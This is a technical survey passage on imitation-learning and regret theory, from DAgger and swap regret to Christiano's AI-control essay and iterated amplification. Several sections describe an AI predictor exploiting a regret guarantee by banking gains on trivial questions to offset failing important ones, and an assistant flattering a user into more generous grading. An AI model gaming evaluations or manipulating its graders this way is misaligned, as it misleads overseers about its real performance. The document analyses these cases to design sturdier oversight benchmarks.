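If regret is sublinear, the last term vanishes. The policies' average error on their own states is then at most about $\varepsilon$, so at least one policy has an error that low. Retraining on all past data picks the policy that would have done best so far, which gives sublinear regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its upward curvature is everywhere above some positive minimum. Any other no-regret algorithm would also work.

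The remaining step is from errors to rewards. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The performance-difference lemma, with the teacher as the old policy, then gives

$$V(\pi_E) - V(\pi) \;\le\; u\,h\,\varepsilon.$$

For $h = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a learner with $u = 1$ loses at most 0.1, whereas the bound for cloning is 10. The bounds differ because DAgger measures $\varepsilon$ on the learner's states, including those reached after a mistake, while cloning measures it only on the teacher's states. The same $\varepsilon$ may be harder to reach with DAgger, though, because one policy has to match the teacher in a wider variety of states.

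The advantage also depends on $u$. If the teacher can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small. In the Heaven or Hell problem, one wrong action can lose nearly all the reward, so $u$ is close to $h$ and the bound is again $h^2\varepsilon$.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human teacher and a track that the kart could fall off. Cloning didn't improve with more data, because the teacher's laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger's kart stopped falling off within 15 rounds of one lap each. SMILe, a relative of SEARN, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against an obstacle. Its teacher, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the clone's training data had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle.

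### AggreVaTe and no-regret policy iteration

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. Ross and Bagnell point out that this can fail badly for a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the teacher goes straight, which is very easy to imitate, so a learner that drives off immediately could have a low loss.

Their 2014 method, AggreVaTe, uses the teacher's cost-to-go, the total cost from a given point if the teacher finishes the task. The learner runs its own policy up to a random moment and tries an action. The teacher then finishes the task, and the learner records the cost. With rewards in place of costs, this gives an estimate of $Q^{\pi_E}(s,a)$ in a state the learner itself reached. The learner pools these estimates over all rounds and trains a policy to choose the actions with the highest values.

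By the performance-difference lemma, these values in the states the learner visits determine how far the learner falls short of the teacher. With a no-regret algorithm, the average shortfall is eventually at most $h$ times the loss per decision of the best policy in the learner's class. This loss is measured relative to always taking the action that $Q^{\pi_E}$ ranks highest.

The learner's actions can also have higher values than the teacher's, so the learner can outperform the teacher. If its class of policies is rich enough, AggreVaTe approaches the policy that chooses the best action given that the teacher will take every later one. This is one round of Howard's policy iteration, with the teacher as the old policy. AggreVaTe never performs a second round, because it always estimates an action's value with the teacher acting afterwards.

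This assumption can also mislead the learner. Suppose a short road runs along a narrow ridge and a longer one is safe. The teacher can drive the ridge, but no policy in the learner's class can. The teacher's cost-to-go is lower on the ridge road, so the learner heads for it and eventually falls, even though it could have driven the safe road. AggreVaTe also needs many attempts at the task, because each attempt gives only one cost estimate, whereas DAgger gets a label for every decision.

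Ross and Bagnell's no-regret policy iteration exchanges the two roles. The starting states come from a fixed exploration distribution $\nu$, such as the states a teacher visits, and the learner's current policy finishes the task. The cost-to-go is now the learner's own, so it reflects what the learner can really do on the ridge. The average value $\bar V$ of the learner's policies then satisfies, for every policy $\pi'$ in its class,

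$$V(\pi') - \bar V \;\le\; h\,\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T} + h\,Q_{\max}\,D(\nu,\pi'),$$

where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost-to-go and $D(\nu,\pi')$, which lies between 0 and 2, measures how far the exploration states are from those that $\pi'$ visits. The learner can compete with any policy that visits the right states, whether or not the teacher is any good. But for $h = 100$ the factor $h\,Q_{\max}$ can be 10,000, and no policy can have a value above 100, so the bound is then informative only if $D$ is below 0.01. A teacher who always takes the ridge supplies almost no states from the safe road. Letting $\nu$ move towards the states of the best policy would solve this, but Ross and Bagnell knew of no method that guarantees it.

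### LOLS: learning from a poor teacher

A learner that only matches its teacher is sometimes useless. For example, if a company already has a program that lays out its web page, it can keep that program rather than switch to a learner that does almost as well. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) start from this problem in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*.

Their algorithm, LOLS, combines the two kinds of cost-to-go. The learner's policy always chooses the path up to the decision under study. After each alternative, the teacher finishes the task with probability $w$, and otherwise the learner does. The score comes from the finished result, for example by comparing it with the correct answer in the training data. If $\bar\pi$ is the average of the learner's policies, then

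$$w\,\big[V(\pi_E)-V(\bar\pi)\big] + (1-w)\sum_{i=1}^{h}\Big[\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\,i}_{\bar\pi}}\,Q^{\bar\pi}(s,\pi) - V(\bar\pi)\Big] \;\le\; h\,\delta.$$

Here $d^{\,i}_{\bar\pi}$ is the distribution of states at the learner's $i$-th decision, and $Q$ counts only the reward still to come. The first bracket is regret to the teacher. The second is regret to a one-step deviation, which is what the learner could gain by changing only how it makes its $i$-th decision. The term $\delta$ measures how well the learner solves the training problems in LOLS.

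Let $w = 0.5$ and $h\delta = 0.02$, with values between 0 and 1. Regret to one-step deviations is never negative, so the learner can be at most 0.04 below the teacher. If it only equals the teacher, the one-step gains total at most 0.04, so the learner is close to a local optimum, a policy that no single change would improve. If those gains total 0.20, the learner must be at least 0.16 above the teacher. The learner is therefore either nearly locally optimal or clearly better than its teacher. A poor teacher doesn't limit how well the learner can do, but the local optimum the learner reaches may still be mediocre.

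The bound is weaker than it looks because $\delta$ need not vanish, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted class of policies. One action may be best if the teacher finishes and another if the learner finishes, and the learner has to choose between them.

Chang and colleagues tested LOLS on parsing, where the learner decides, for each word in a sentence, which other word it depends on. They used three teachers: an optimal one, one that acts arbitrarily whenever the right choice isn't obvious, and one that always acts arbitrarily. The table gives the percentage of words the learner attached correctly. In the first three rows, the learner's policy chose the path up to each decision.

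| | Optimal teacher | Weaker teacher | Arbitrary teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher finishes, much as in AggreVaTe | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Either finishes with equal probability (LOLS) | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learner finishes | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| SEARN | 84.0 | 81.1 | 63.4 |

LOLS loses almost nothing when the teacher is optimal and gains 13.6 points over the first method when the teacher is arbitrary. It can do this because it measures success against the correct parse rather than the teacher's choices, so a bad teacher only adds noise to the comparison of alternatives.

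Reaching a local optimum can take a very long time. Chang and colleagues consider a task with two actions at each of $h$ decisions, where a policy is a string of $h$ zeros and ones and a one-step deviation changes one digit. Suppose an algorithm is given the exact value of every neighbouring policy and always moves to the best one. With $h = 3$, it might go from 000 to 001, 011, 111 and finally 110. It can never return to a neighbour it passed over, because the policy it chose instead was at least as good and each later move has only raised the value. Even so, values can be arranged so that the algorithm visits a fixed fraction of all $2^h$ policies before it stops, so each additional decision roughly doubles the number of moves.

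### When no single policy can keep regret low

DAgger's guarantee uses a convex loss as a stand-in for the number of disagreements. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, studied learners that minimise disagreements directly. They proved that if the learner must pick one policy from its class in each round, its static regret grows linearly on some problems, even if it picks at random.

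A small maze shows how this can happen. The class has two policies, "always left" and "always right". Going left at the start leads to a corridor where the teacher always goes right, and going right leads to one where the teacher always goes left. With ten decisions, whichever policy the learner picks disagrees with the teacher at least 90% of the time. But in every state exactly one of the two policies agrees with the teacher, so over all rounds the better one disagrees at most half the time. The learner's average regret is therefore at least 0.4 per round, however long it trains. The learner's random choice itself produces the states on which the learner does badly, whereas in ordinary online learning an adversary has to guess that choice.

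A learner can avoid this problem by drawing a new policy at random before every decision. If it tosses a coin each time, it disagrees with the teacher only half of the time. Li and Zhang show that algorithms that adjust such mixtures can keep static regret to the order of $\sqrt T$. Low static regret means only that the learner does about as well as the best policy in the class, which in the maze is a poor imitation of the teacher. Achieving sublinear dynamic regret is impractical even with mixtures, because it is at least as hard as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a problem with no known fast algorithm.

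### When cloning is enough

The $h^2\varepsilon$ bound made interaction with the teacher look essential. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain conditions it isn't. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for training language models, which penalises the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's action. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same state and the learner's class $\Pi$ contains the teacher's policy, then after $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-p$,

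$$V(\pi_E) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/p)}{n},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the clone and $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The length of the task doesn't appear. With $R = 1$, a million candidate policies and $p = 0.05$, about 1,400 demonstrations bring the shortfall below 0.1, whether the task has ten decisions or ten thousand.

The proof uses whole attempts instead of single decisions. The clone and the teacher follow the same path until they first disagree, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same on the teacher's attempts as on the clone's. The change in states therefore doesn't affect this probability. An attempt without a disagreement earns the same reward as the teacher's, so the shortfall is at most $R$ times this probability. Training with the logarithmic loss bounds the probability directly.

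Interaction can't improve on this result in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, interactive or not, has a shortfall of order $h/n$. This matches the bound for cloning when the total reward can be as large as $h$.

DAgger can still be better if the learner needs a separate rule for each step, because $\log|\Pi|$ then grows with $h$. If the class doesn't contain the teacher's policy, compounding errors can return. Interaction can also help a learner that explores deliberately. In one example, a single state reveals which of two possible teachers is the real one, but neither the teacher nor DAgger ever visits it.

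In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the clone's shortfall didn't grow with task length for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game Beamrider, but it did for a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex policy.

### Noisy teachers

On-policy distillation is a method for language models that is related to DAgger. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in the student's text. In practice this often works better than cloning, even when the student has the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle copy it exactly. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, attribute the difference to noise. At each step, their teacher follows a good policy $\pi_E$ with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise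 draws its action from a noise distribution. The student sees only this noisy teacher but is judged against $\pi_E$.

Noise in the demonstrations compounds for a clone. At $\eta = 0.05$, only one demonstration in 169 gets through 100 steps without noise, and only about one in $2\times10^{22}$ gets through 1,000. Most demonstrations go off course and contain little information about the later stages of a clean attempt. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations must grow exponentially with $h$ in the worst case, even if the learner knows exactly what the noise is like. When the student writes the text itself, each of the teacher's slips spoils one label but leaves the next state unchanged. Their algorithm NAIL therefore needs a number of rounds that grows only as $h^2$.

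They then trained small models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, step by step. The teacher made an error with probability 0.2 at each token, and everything it wrote after its first error was random. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. Two practical versions of NAIL, which always write the student's most probable token instead of sampling, reached perfect accuracy. When the teacher made no errors, cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' analysis would suggest.

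One experiment used a teacher so random that it solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM-8K. One version of NAIL still learned to solve some, while cloning and standard on-policy distillation solved none. The student surpassed its teacher without seeing a reward, but the theory guarantees only that it can approach the teacher's policy without the noise. LOLS is not limited to that policy's performance because it has access to true scores.

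Most of these guarantees require the student to know what the noise is like. Otherwise, a teacher who keeps making the same mistake may look exactly like one who intends that action. The guarantee for unknown noise therefore requires that the teacher's policy without noise be deterministic, and that the noise be limited in amount and not too concentrated on any one action.

### A teacher that doesn't depend on the learner

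All these methods assume that the teacher does not depend on the learner. DAgger pools the labels from every round, which makes sense only if the teacher would still give the same labels. AggreVaTe pools costs-to-go in the same way. The LOLS theorem compares every policy with the same $V(\pi_E)$, and the clean policy behind a noisy teacher also stays fixed. No-regret policy iteration uses the learner's changing cost-to-go, but its exploration states and rewards come from outside the learner.

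This assumption fails when the teacher improves along with its student. Suppose the teacher in the kart game steers hard left at a bend in the first round, then finds a better line and steers hard right there in the tenth. Both labels stay in the collection. A controller that minimises squared error, like the one in Ross and colleagues' experiment, gives them equal weight and steers straight ahead.

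## Benchmarks defined as modifications of the learner, 2003–2015

Some benchmarks are defined in terms of the learner, so they change whenever it does, unlike DAgger's teacher, which must stay fixed. Paul Christiano proposed such a benchmark for AI safety in a 2015 essay, *Online guarantees and AI control*. By then, game theorists and computer scientists had worked out how a learner can have low regret relative to modified versions of itself.

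### The surplus argument

The essay is about a predictor, Predict, that people want to use as a component of larger systems. To reason about those systems, they need a precise assumption about how good Predict is. Christiano prefers an online guarantee, meaning low static regret relative to some comparison class of predictors on any sequence of data. If the class contains every strategy a human could carry out, Predict is a human-level predictor.

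That guarantee allows disastrous behaviour. Suppose Predict can forecast some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each time it does, it gains a little on the human benchmark, and these gains can later offset the loss from a wrong answer to a question that matters.

In the table, a correct answer scores 1. The human gets 50% of the 900 trivial questions right and Predict gets 70%, a gain of 0.2 per question, or 180 in total. The human gets all 100 important questions right and Predict gets them all wrong.

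| | 900 trivial questions | 100 important questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Predict | 630 | 0 | 630 |
| Human who consults Predict | 630 | 100 | 730 |

Predict finishes 80 ahead of the human, so its regret relative to the human is −80. It could have failed another 80 important questions and still tied with the human. But it finishes 100 behind a human who uses Predict's answers on the trivial questions and ignores them on the important ones.

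Christiano's remedy is to compare Predict with "simple modifications" of Predict. He gives two examples of such a class. The first is all strategies available to people who can consult Predict, and the second is all linear predictors that take Predict's output as an extra feature. A person can consult Predict and ignore it, so the first class includes the unaided human, and the new guarantee is at least as strong as the old one. The first class also includes the team in the table's last row, which rules out the surplus trick.

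Christiano called this "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least", without giving a reason. One obvious worry is circularity, since a better Predict also makes the team better. The theory of swap regret shows that circularity alone doesn't rule out a regret guarantee.

### Swap regret and Φ-regret

Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret* (2007), give the example of a client who tells an investment program that "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". Suppose the program bought Apple on 20 days, earning 1 each day, and IBM on 10 other days, earning nothing. Microsoft would have earned 1 on each of the IBM days and nothing on the Apple days, while Apple would have earned nothing on the IBM days. The program earned 20 in total, the same as the best single stock, Apple, would have earned, so its static regret is zero. But replacing IBM with Microsoft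 would have raised the total to 30.

Swap regret measures this kind of shortfall. Let the learner choose among $N$ actions, taking action $i$ in round $t$ with probability $p_{t,i}$, and let $\ell_{t,i}$ be that action's loss. A swap function $F$ names a replacement for each action. Then

$$\text{SwapRegret}_T = \max_F \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{t,i}\,\big(\ell_{t,i} - \ell_{t,F(i)}\big).$$

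With ten actions there are ten billion swap functions. Static regret uses only the ten that replace every action with the same one, so swap regret is never smaller than static regret.

Greenwald and Jafari (2003), in *A General Class of No-Regret Learning Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria*, had already generalised the idea to any set $\Phi$ of modifications. If $x_t$ is the learner's decision and $f_t$ the payoff function,

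$$\text{Regret}_\Phi(T) = \max_{\phi\in\Phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_t(\phi(x_t)) - f_t(x_t)\big].$$

The benchmark decision $\phi(x_t)$ moves whenever the learner does, but the rule $\phi$ stays the same throughout.

When a benchmark is made from the learner's own play, a better policy can have higher regret. Blum and Mansour describe a process in which every loss is a coin flip, except that each of the $N$ actions in turn is very slightly better for $T/N$ rounds. The policy with the lowest expected loss switches to the better action each time. Its swap regret compares it, in each of these $N$ stretches, with whichever action happened to do best there, and so is of order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$, against $\sqrt{T\log N}$ for a policy that never changes action. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, these are about 480 and 150, ignoring constants, even though the switching policy's expected total loss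 is lower by 0.9.

### Playing a fixed point

The standard way to get low Φ-regret is to run an ordinary no-regret algorithm as an inner learner, with the modifications as its options. Each round has four steps.

1. The inner learner puts a weight on each modification. The weighted average is itself a modification, $\phi_t$.
2. The outer learner finds a decision that $\phi_t$ leaves unchanged, $\phi_t(x_t) = x_t$, and plays it.
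3. The world reveals the payoff function $f_t$.
4. The inner learner receives $f_t(\phi(x_t))$ for every modification $\phi$ and updates its weights.

The inner learner's static regret to a fixed modification $\phi$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_t(\phi(x_t)) - f_t(\phi_t(x_t))\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_t(\phi(x_t)) - f_t(x_t)\big].$$

The two sides are equal because $x_t$ is a fixed point, and the right-hand side is the outer learner's regret to $\phi$. The outer learner's static guarantee therefore also holds against a moving benchmark. Hazan and Kale's *Computational Equivalence of Fixed Points and No Regret Algorithms* (2007) shows that for $K$ modifications the regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log K}$.

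A two-action case of Blum and Mansour's version shows why step 2 matters. They run one copy of an ordinary algorithm for each action, and copy $i$ assigns probabilities to the actions that could be played in place of action $i$. Suppose copy 1 assigns action 1 probability 0.7 and copy 2 assigns it 0.6. If the learner starts with probability $p$ on action 1 and then makes these replacements, it ends with probability $0.7p + 0.6(1-p)$ on action 1. This equals $p$ when $p = 2/3$, so the learner uses that probability.

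Suppose action 1 has a loss of 1 and action 2 has a loss of 0. The learner's expected loss is then 0.67. The learner scales each copy's loss by the probability of that copy's action, so copy 1 loses $2/3 \times 0.7 = 0.47$ and copy 2 loses $1/3 \times 0.6 = 0.20$. These add up to the learner's expected loss. If the learner had played action 1 with probability 0.9, it would have lost 0.90 and the copies only 0.69, so the copies' guarantees would not have covered the remaining 0.21.

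Adding up the copies' regrets gives a swap regret of order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$. Static regret, which uses a weaker benchmark, is of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt N$.

Finding the fixed point is easy here because swap functions act linearly on probabilities, but it can be very hard for general modifications. Hazan and Kale prove that, for a finite set of modifications, an efficient algorithm with low Φ-regret exists if and only if there is an efficient way to approximate fixed points of the modifications' weighted averages.

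The other half of the proof starts with a modification $\phi$ and any algorithm with low Φ-regret, run on invented payoffs. Whenever the algorithm plays a point that $\phi$ would move by more than $\varepsilon$, the payoff rewards movement in that direction, so that the point scores 0 and the modified point scores more than $\varepsilon$. After $T$ such rounds the regret is above $\varepsilon T$. If the algorithm's regret never exceeds $\sqrt T$, then for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it must play an approximate fixed point within 10,000 rounds. Some fixed points are Nash equilibria, so for some sets of modifications, achieving low Φ-regret must be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

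The theorem assumes that the learner plays a single point in each round. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games*, found a much less demanding method for a learner that can randomise. The learner can start anywhere, apply $\phi$ repeatedly, and play one of the first $L$ points at random. Applying $\phi$ once more changes the average of these points by at most a constant multiple of $1/L$, and with linear payoffs only the average matters. For $\phi(x) = 1 - x$, a learner that starts at 0 plays 0 and 1 half the time each and has no regret to $\phi$, even though $\phi$ would change every decision it makes. Low regret to one's own modifications is therefore no evidence that the learner has settled on a policy.

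### How many rounds it takes

Blum and Mansour's method needs about $N\log N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to bring average swap regret down to $\varepsilon$, while static regret needs only $\log N/\varepsilon^2$. That makes swap regret impractical when each action is a whole poker strategy or a whole policy. Blum and Mansour asked whether a faster method existed, and two groups found one in 2023. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, by Peng and Rubinstein, gives a method that needs only $(\log N/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, by Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, proves that if an algorithm reaches average static regret $\varepsilon$ in $M$ rounds, then another reaches average swap regret $\varepsilon + 1/d$ in $M^d$ rounds. The number of actions doesn't appear in this bound, so the result also covers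 some infinite action sets.

Because of the exponent, the new method is useful only when rough accuracy is enough. With $10^{12}$ actions and a target of 0.5, the new method needs about $4\times10^{10}$ rounds and the old one about $10^{14}$, ignoring constants. At a target of 0.2, the new method needs more than $10^{34}$ rounds and the old one about $7\times10^{14}$. Both groups proved lower bounds showing that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

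Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) strengthened the negative results in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*. They showed that in games with sequential moves, the number of rounds needed to make average swap regret very small can grow exponentially with the dimension of the strategy set, even for a learner with unlimited computing power. Smaller classes of modifications, such as linear maps and low-degree polynomials, remain tractable. Full swap regret is also easier to minimize when the decision is a single number and the losses are convex. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ in this case, improving on the previous best of $T^{2/3}$.

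The word "simple" in Christiano's proposal therefore matters, because a learner can compete with simple modifications of itself but not, in general, with every modification.

### A human consulting the model

Christiano's class of linear predictors fits the theory well. Let $p_t$ be the forecast, $y_t$ the outcome and $x_t$ the other features, and let a modified forecast add a correction $c_t = c(x_t, p_t)$. With squared error, the modification improves on the original by

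$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[(p_t-y_t)^2 - (p_t+c_t-y_t)^2\big] \;\le\; 2\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\,(y_t-p_t).$$

The right-hand sum measures whether the forecast's errors correlate with the correction. Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* how to keep such sums sublinear for any class of corrections for which an ordinary no-regret algorithm exists, including linear ones with bounded weights. A forecaster trained this way does nearly as well as every linear predictor in the class that uses the forecaster's own output as a feature.

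The surplus trick also has a simple fix if someone can mark the important questions in advance. Blum and Mansour's "time selection" bounds regret separately on chosen groups of rounds. Here the two options are the human and the original Predict, and the two groups are the trivial and important questions. Again ignoring constants, the combined learner makes about one or two mistakes on the important questions, because the human never errs there, and about 20 more than Predict on the trivial ones. It scores around 708 out of the team's 730. Without such groups, a regret bound limits only total regret. *“Max out the regret during training” is extremely infeasible*, a later exchange with Christiano, points out that a model could get the next 1,000 questions wrong and still satisfy the bound.

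The benchmark "all strategies that humans could implement if they could consult Predict" fits Φ-regret much less well, because Φ-regret requires a list of modifications or a formula for them, and nobody can write down every way of using an adviser. A person may also put several different questions to Predict before answering one, so the modified answer depends on Predict's whole policy, not just its answer to that question. This means $x_t$ would have to be the policy itself, and step 2 would require finding a policy that consultation leaves unchanged, which is the fixed point of amplification.

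Step 4 is also hard to carry out because it needs the score of every modification in every round. For each strategy, a person would have to use Predict to answer the question, and someone would then have to score the answer. At 20 minutes a question, answering 1,000 questions with one strategy takes 333 hours, not counting the scoring. In pure prediction, the next data point is enough to score every strategy at once, and according to the essay, regret then grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. When feedback arrives only for the action taken, regret generally grows in proportion to the size of the class, since the learner may have to try each strategy. For a million strategies, the logarithmic factor is about 14, while the proportional factor is 1,000,000.

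Even a complete record of scores may not show how a different learner would have done, because the scores can depend on the learner's earlier actions. Suppose a user grades an assistant more generously after a month of flattery. Φ-regret compares the assistant's score with what a blunter answer would have scored under the same generous grading. *Policy* regret, which *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) introduces, compares it with what a blunt assistant would have scored from a user who had received blunt answers all along. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the environment can react to the entire past. If the environment's memory is bounded, an algorithm with a standard regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ can be converted into one with a policy regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$. Christiano distinguishes the same two kinds of guarantee and thinks the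 one with fixed payoffs is more useful for AI control. A plausible reason is that it does not reward the agent for changing how its user grades.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest formal result in which a human takes part. A model with a large dataset and a doctor who has examined the patient take turns stating a prediction until they roughly agree. Each must be calibrated, meaning that their predictions are right on average, given the prediction they just made and the other's previous one. On at least 90% of days, the two then come within 0.1 of each other after at most 1,000 messages, and their final predictions have a lower squared error than either party's first ones. If they exchange recommended treatments instead of numbers, 100 messages are enough. These are worst-case figures, but the guarantee requires the doctor to take part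 in every case and the true outcome to be known before the next case.

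## Iterated amplification and its regret argument, 2016–2018

A person who can consult a model is a better benchmark than the person alone, but no person can take part in every decision. Christiano's amplification scheme therefore trains the model to reproduce the answers the two give together. He proposed the first version, ALBA, in 2016, and later versions are called iterated amplification.

In ALBA, a human scores the behaviour of a weak agent, and reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to earn higher scores. Copies of the trained agent then help to score the next agent, which can be somewhat more capable than the first. In a talk, Christiano (2017) called this "bootstrapping reward functions" and named producing a good reward function as the key challenge.

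The talk also set the goal of finding an aligned counterpart for whatever kind of AI turns out to work. If the aligned version were weaker, developers would have a reason to skimp on alignment and unaligned systems would gain influence, so matching an unaided human would not be enough.

A learner can either imitate an amplified teacher's answers, in which case it mostly inherits the teacher's mistakes, or maximise the teacher's scores, as in ALBA. Maximising is riskier because the learner may find answers that the teacher wrongly rates highly. The first published experiment used imitation.

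### The training loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, trained a question-answering model $X$ with the help of an expert $H$. A second model, $H'$, learned to stand in for the expert. Four processes ran in parallel:

1. $H$ answers a sample of questions with $X$'s help. $H$ poses a subquestion, $X$ answers it, and after a fixed number of these exchanges $H$ gives a final answer.
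2. $H'$ learns from these transcripts to predict $H$'s subquestions and final answers.
3. $H'$ takes $H$'s place and answers many more questions with $X$'s help.
4. $X$ learns to predict the final answers from step 3 directly, without any subquestions.

At first $X$ answers at random, so its help is useless and $H$ can answer only the easiest questions. Once $X$ learns to answer those, $H$ can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and $X$ then learns to answer the harder ones too. If all goes well, $X$ ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of $H$, much like the one that HCH idealises.

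The stand-in $H'$ saves a lot of the expert's time, because splitting questions and combining answers is easier to learn than the whole task. But $H'$ has to keep learning throughout, because $X$'s subanswers change as $X$ improves, and $H'$ has to predict how $H$ would respond to the new ones. DAgger's learner has a similar problem when it reaches states its teacher never visited.

### Five algorithmic tasks

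The "expert" in the experiment was a short program that could look up single facts, such as where one shuffle moves one item, and split each kind of question into subquestions.

| Task | Question | How $H$ splits it | Calls to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after $k$ identical shuffles of 64 items? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier ones? | Find the two earlier values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
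| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Put 0 in the first blank, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one point in a network from another? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that point | 20,000 |

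To find an item's position after 13 shuffles, $H$ asks $X$ where it is after 6, asks where an item in that position would be after 6 more, and looks up where the last shuffle moves it. $X$ can learn the answers for 6 shuffles once it knows those for 3, and $H$ can work out the answers for 3 from single lookups. $X$ therefore learns correct answers for small values of $k$ first, then for larger ones.

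The shortest-path program is closer to policy iteration, because $X$ supplies both the policy and the values used to improve it. To find the first step of a route, $H$ asks $X$ for a suggestion and compares it with either a second suggestion from $X$ or a random neighbouring point. $H$ then asks $X$ for the remaining distance from each point and keeps the point with the shorter distance.

$X$ never trained on correct answers from outside the loop. Christiano and his co-authors used correct answers only to measure its accuracy and to train a comparison model by ordinary supervised learning. $X$ learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than the comparison model.

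Amplification also took about twice as much computation per question. Each training answer required 3 to 10 calls to both $X$ and $H'$, and $X$ then trained on that answer about ten times, so producing the answer took about as much computation as learning from it.

Amplification saved expert labour because it needed at most 24,000 calls to $H$, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. At one minute each, the calls would take a person 400 hours, and ten million answers would take more than 160,000 hours. Realistic tasks would need far more calls, because splitting a real question is much harder than halving a number.

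Two design choices helped $X$ learn from a moving teacher. The copy of $X$ inside the teacher used weights averaged over about 1,000 training batches, which slowed the teacher's changes and seemed to make training more stable. The problem size also increased in steps from 8 to 64, rising whenever $X$ could predict at least 85% of the teacher's answers. This rule measures only agreement with the current benchmark, so a model that copied a bad teacher would have reached larger problems just as quickly. The rule was safe here because $H$ split every question correctly.

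The experiment provides no evidence on whether people can split real problems this well. Christiano and colleagues argue that the requirement is weak, because a team of ten copies that does only 10% better than one copy still gives that copy something to learn from. They also point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, despite office politics and conflicting interests that copies of $X$ would not have. Training must also cover both the questions people care about and every subquestion that $H$ might ask.

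OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) presented its results as preliminary and said that later experiments would use real people. *EnsemW2S* (2025) builds the teacher differently. It trains several weak models on data with human-level labels and combines their predictions token by token to supervise a stronger model. The stronger model improved on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. The teacher contains no copies of the student, so the student's progress doesn't raise the benchmark.

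### The argument from regret

In the 2018 online exchange about using up regret during training, Christiano explained why amplification might work on tasks whose answers nobody can check. His argument has four steps. In it, $A$ is the model in training, and $\text{Amplify}(A)$ is the slower system that calls $A$ many times.

1. A well-designed amplification procedure turns a task that is "not too hard" into subtasks that are also not too hard, and it succeeds if $A$ does those subtasks well on average.
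2. "Not too hard" means roughly that some model $M$ does the subtasks well and that $A$ has low regret relative to $M$.
3. If $A$ keeps training on the subtasks that come up, it will eventually do them well on average, so $\text{Amplify}(A)$ will usually succeed at the task.
4. The tasks can change over time, as long as a single $M$ would do well on the whole sequence.

If $\ell_i$ is the loss on subtask $i$ and $A_i$ is the version of the model that attempts it, the regret bound gives

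$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(A_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(M) + \frac{\text{Regret}_N}{N}.$$

Suppose $M$ fails 0.5% of subtasks and average regret has fallen to 0.5%. Then $A$ fails at most 1% of them. If each task uses ten subtasks, there are at most 0.1 failures per task on average, so at least 90% of tasks have no failures.

This is a static regret bound, even though the model, its teacher and the tasks all change. Christiano avoids the difficulties of dynamic regret by comparing $A$ with one fixed $M$.

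However, the losses $\ell_i$ come from the moving teacher, since $\text{Amplify}(A)$ scores a sample of $A$'s answers. The bound therefore applies to measured value, and low regret would make $A$ share the teacher's systematic mistakes. A conclusion about true value requires assuming that the teacher judges the subtasks correctly, which depends on how well earlier versions of $A$ did their own subtasks.

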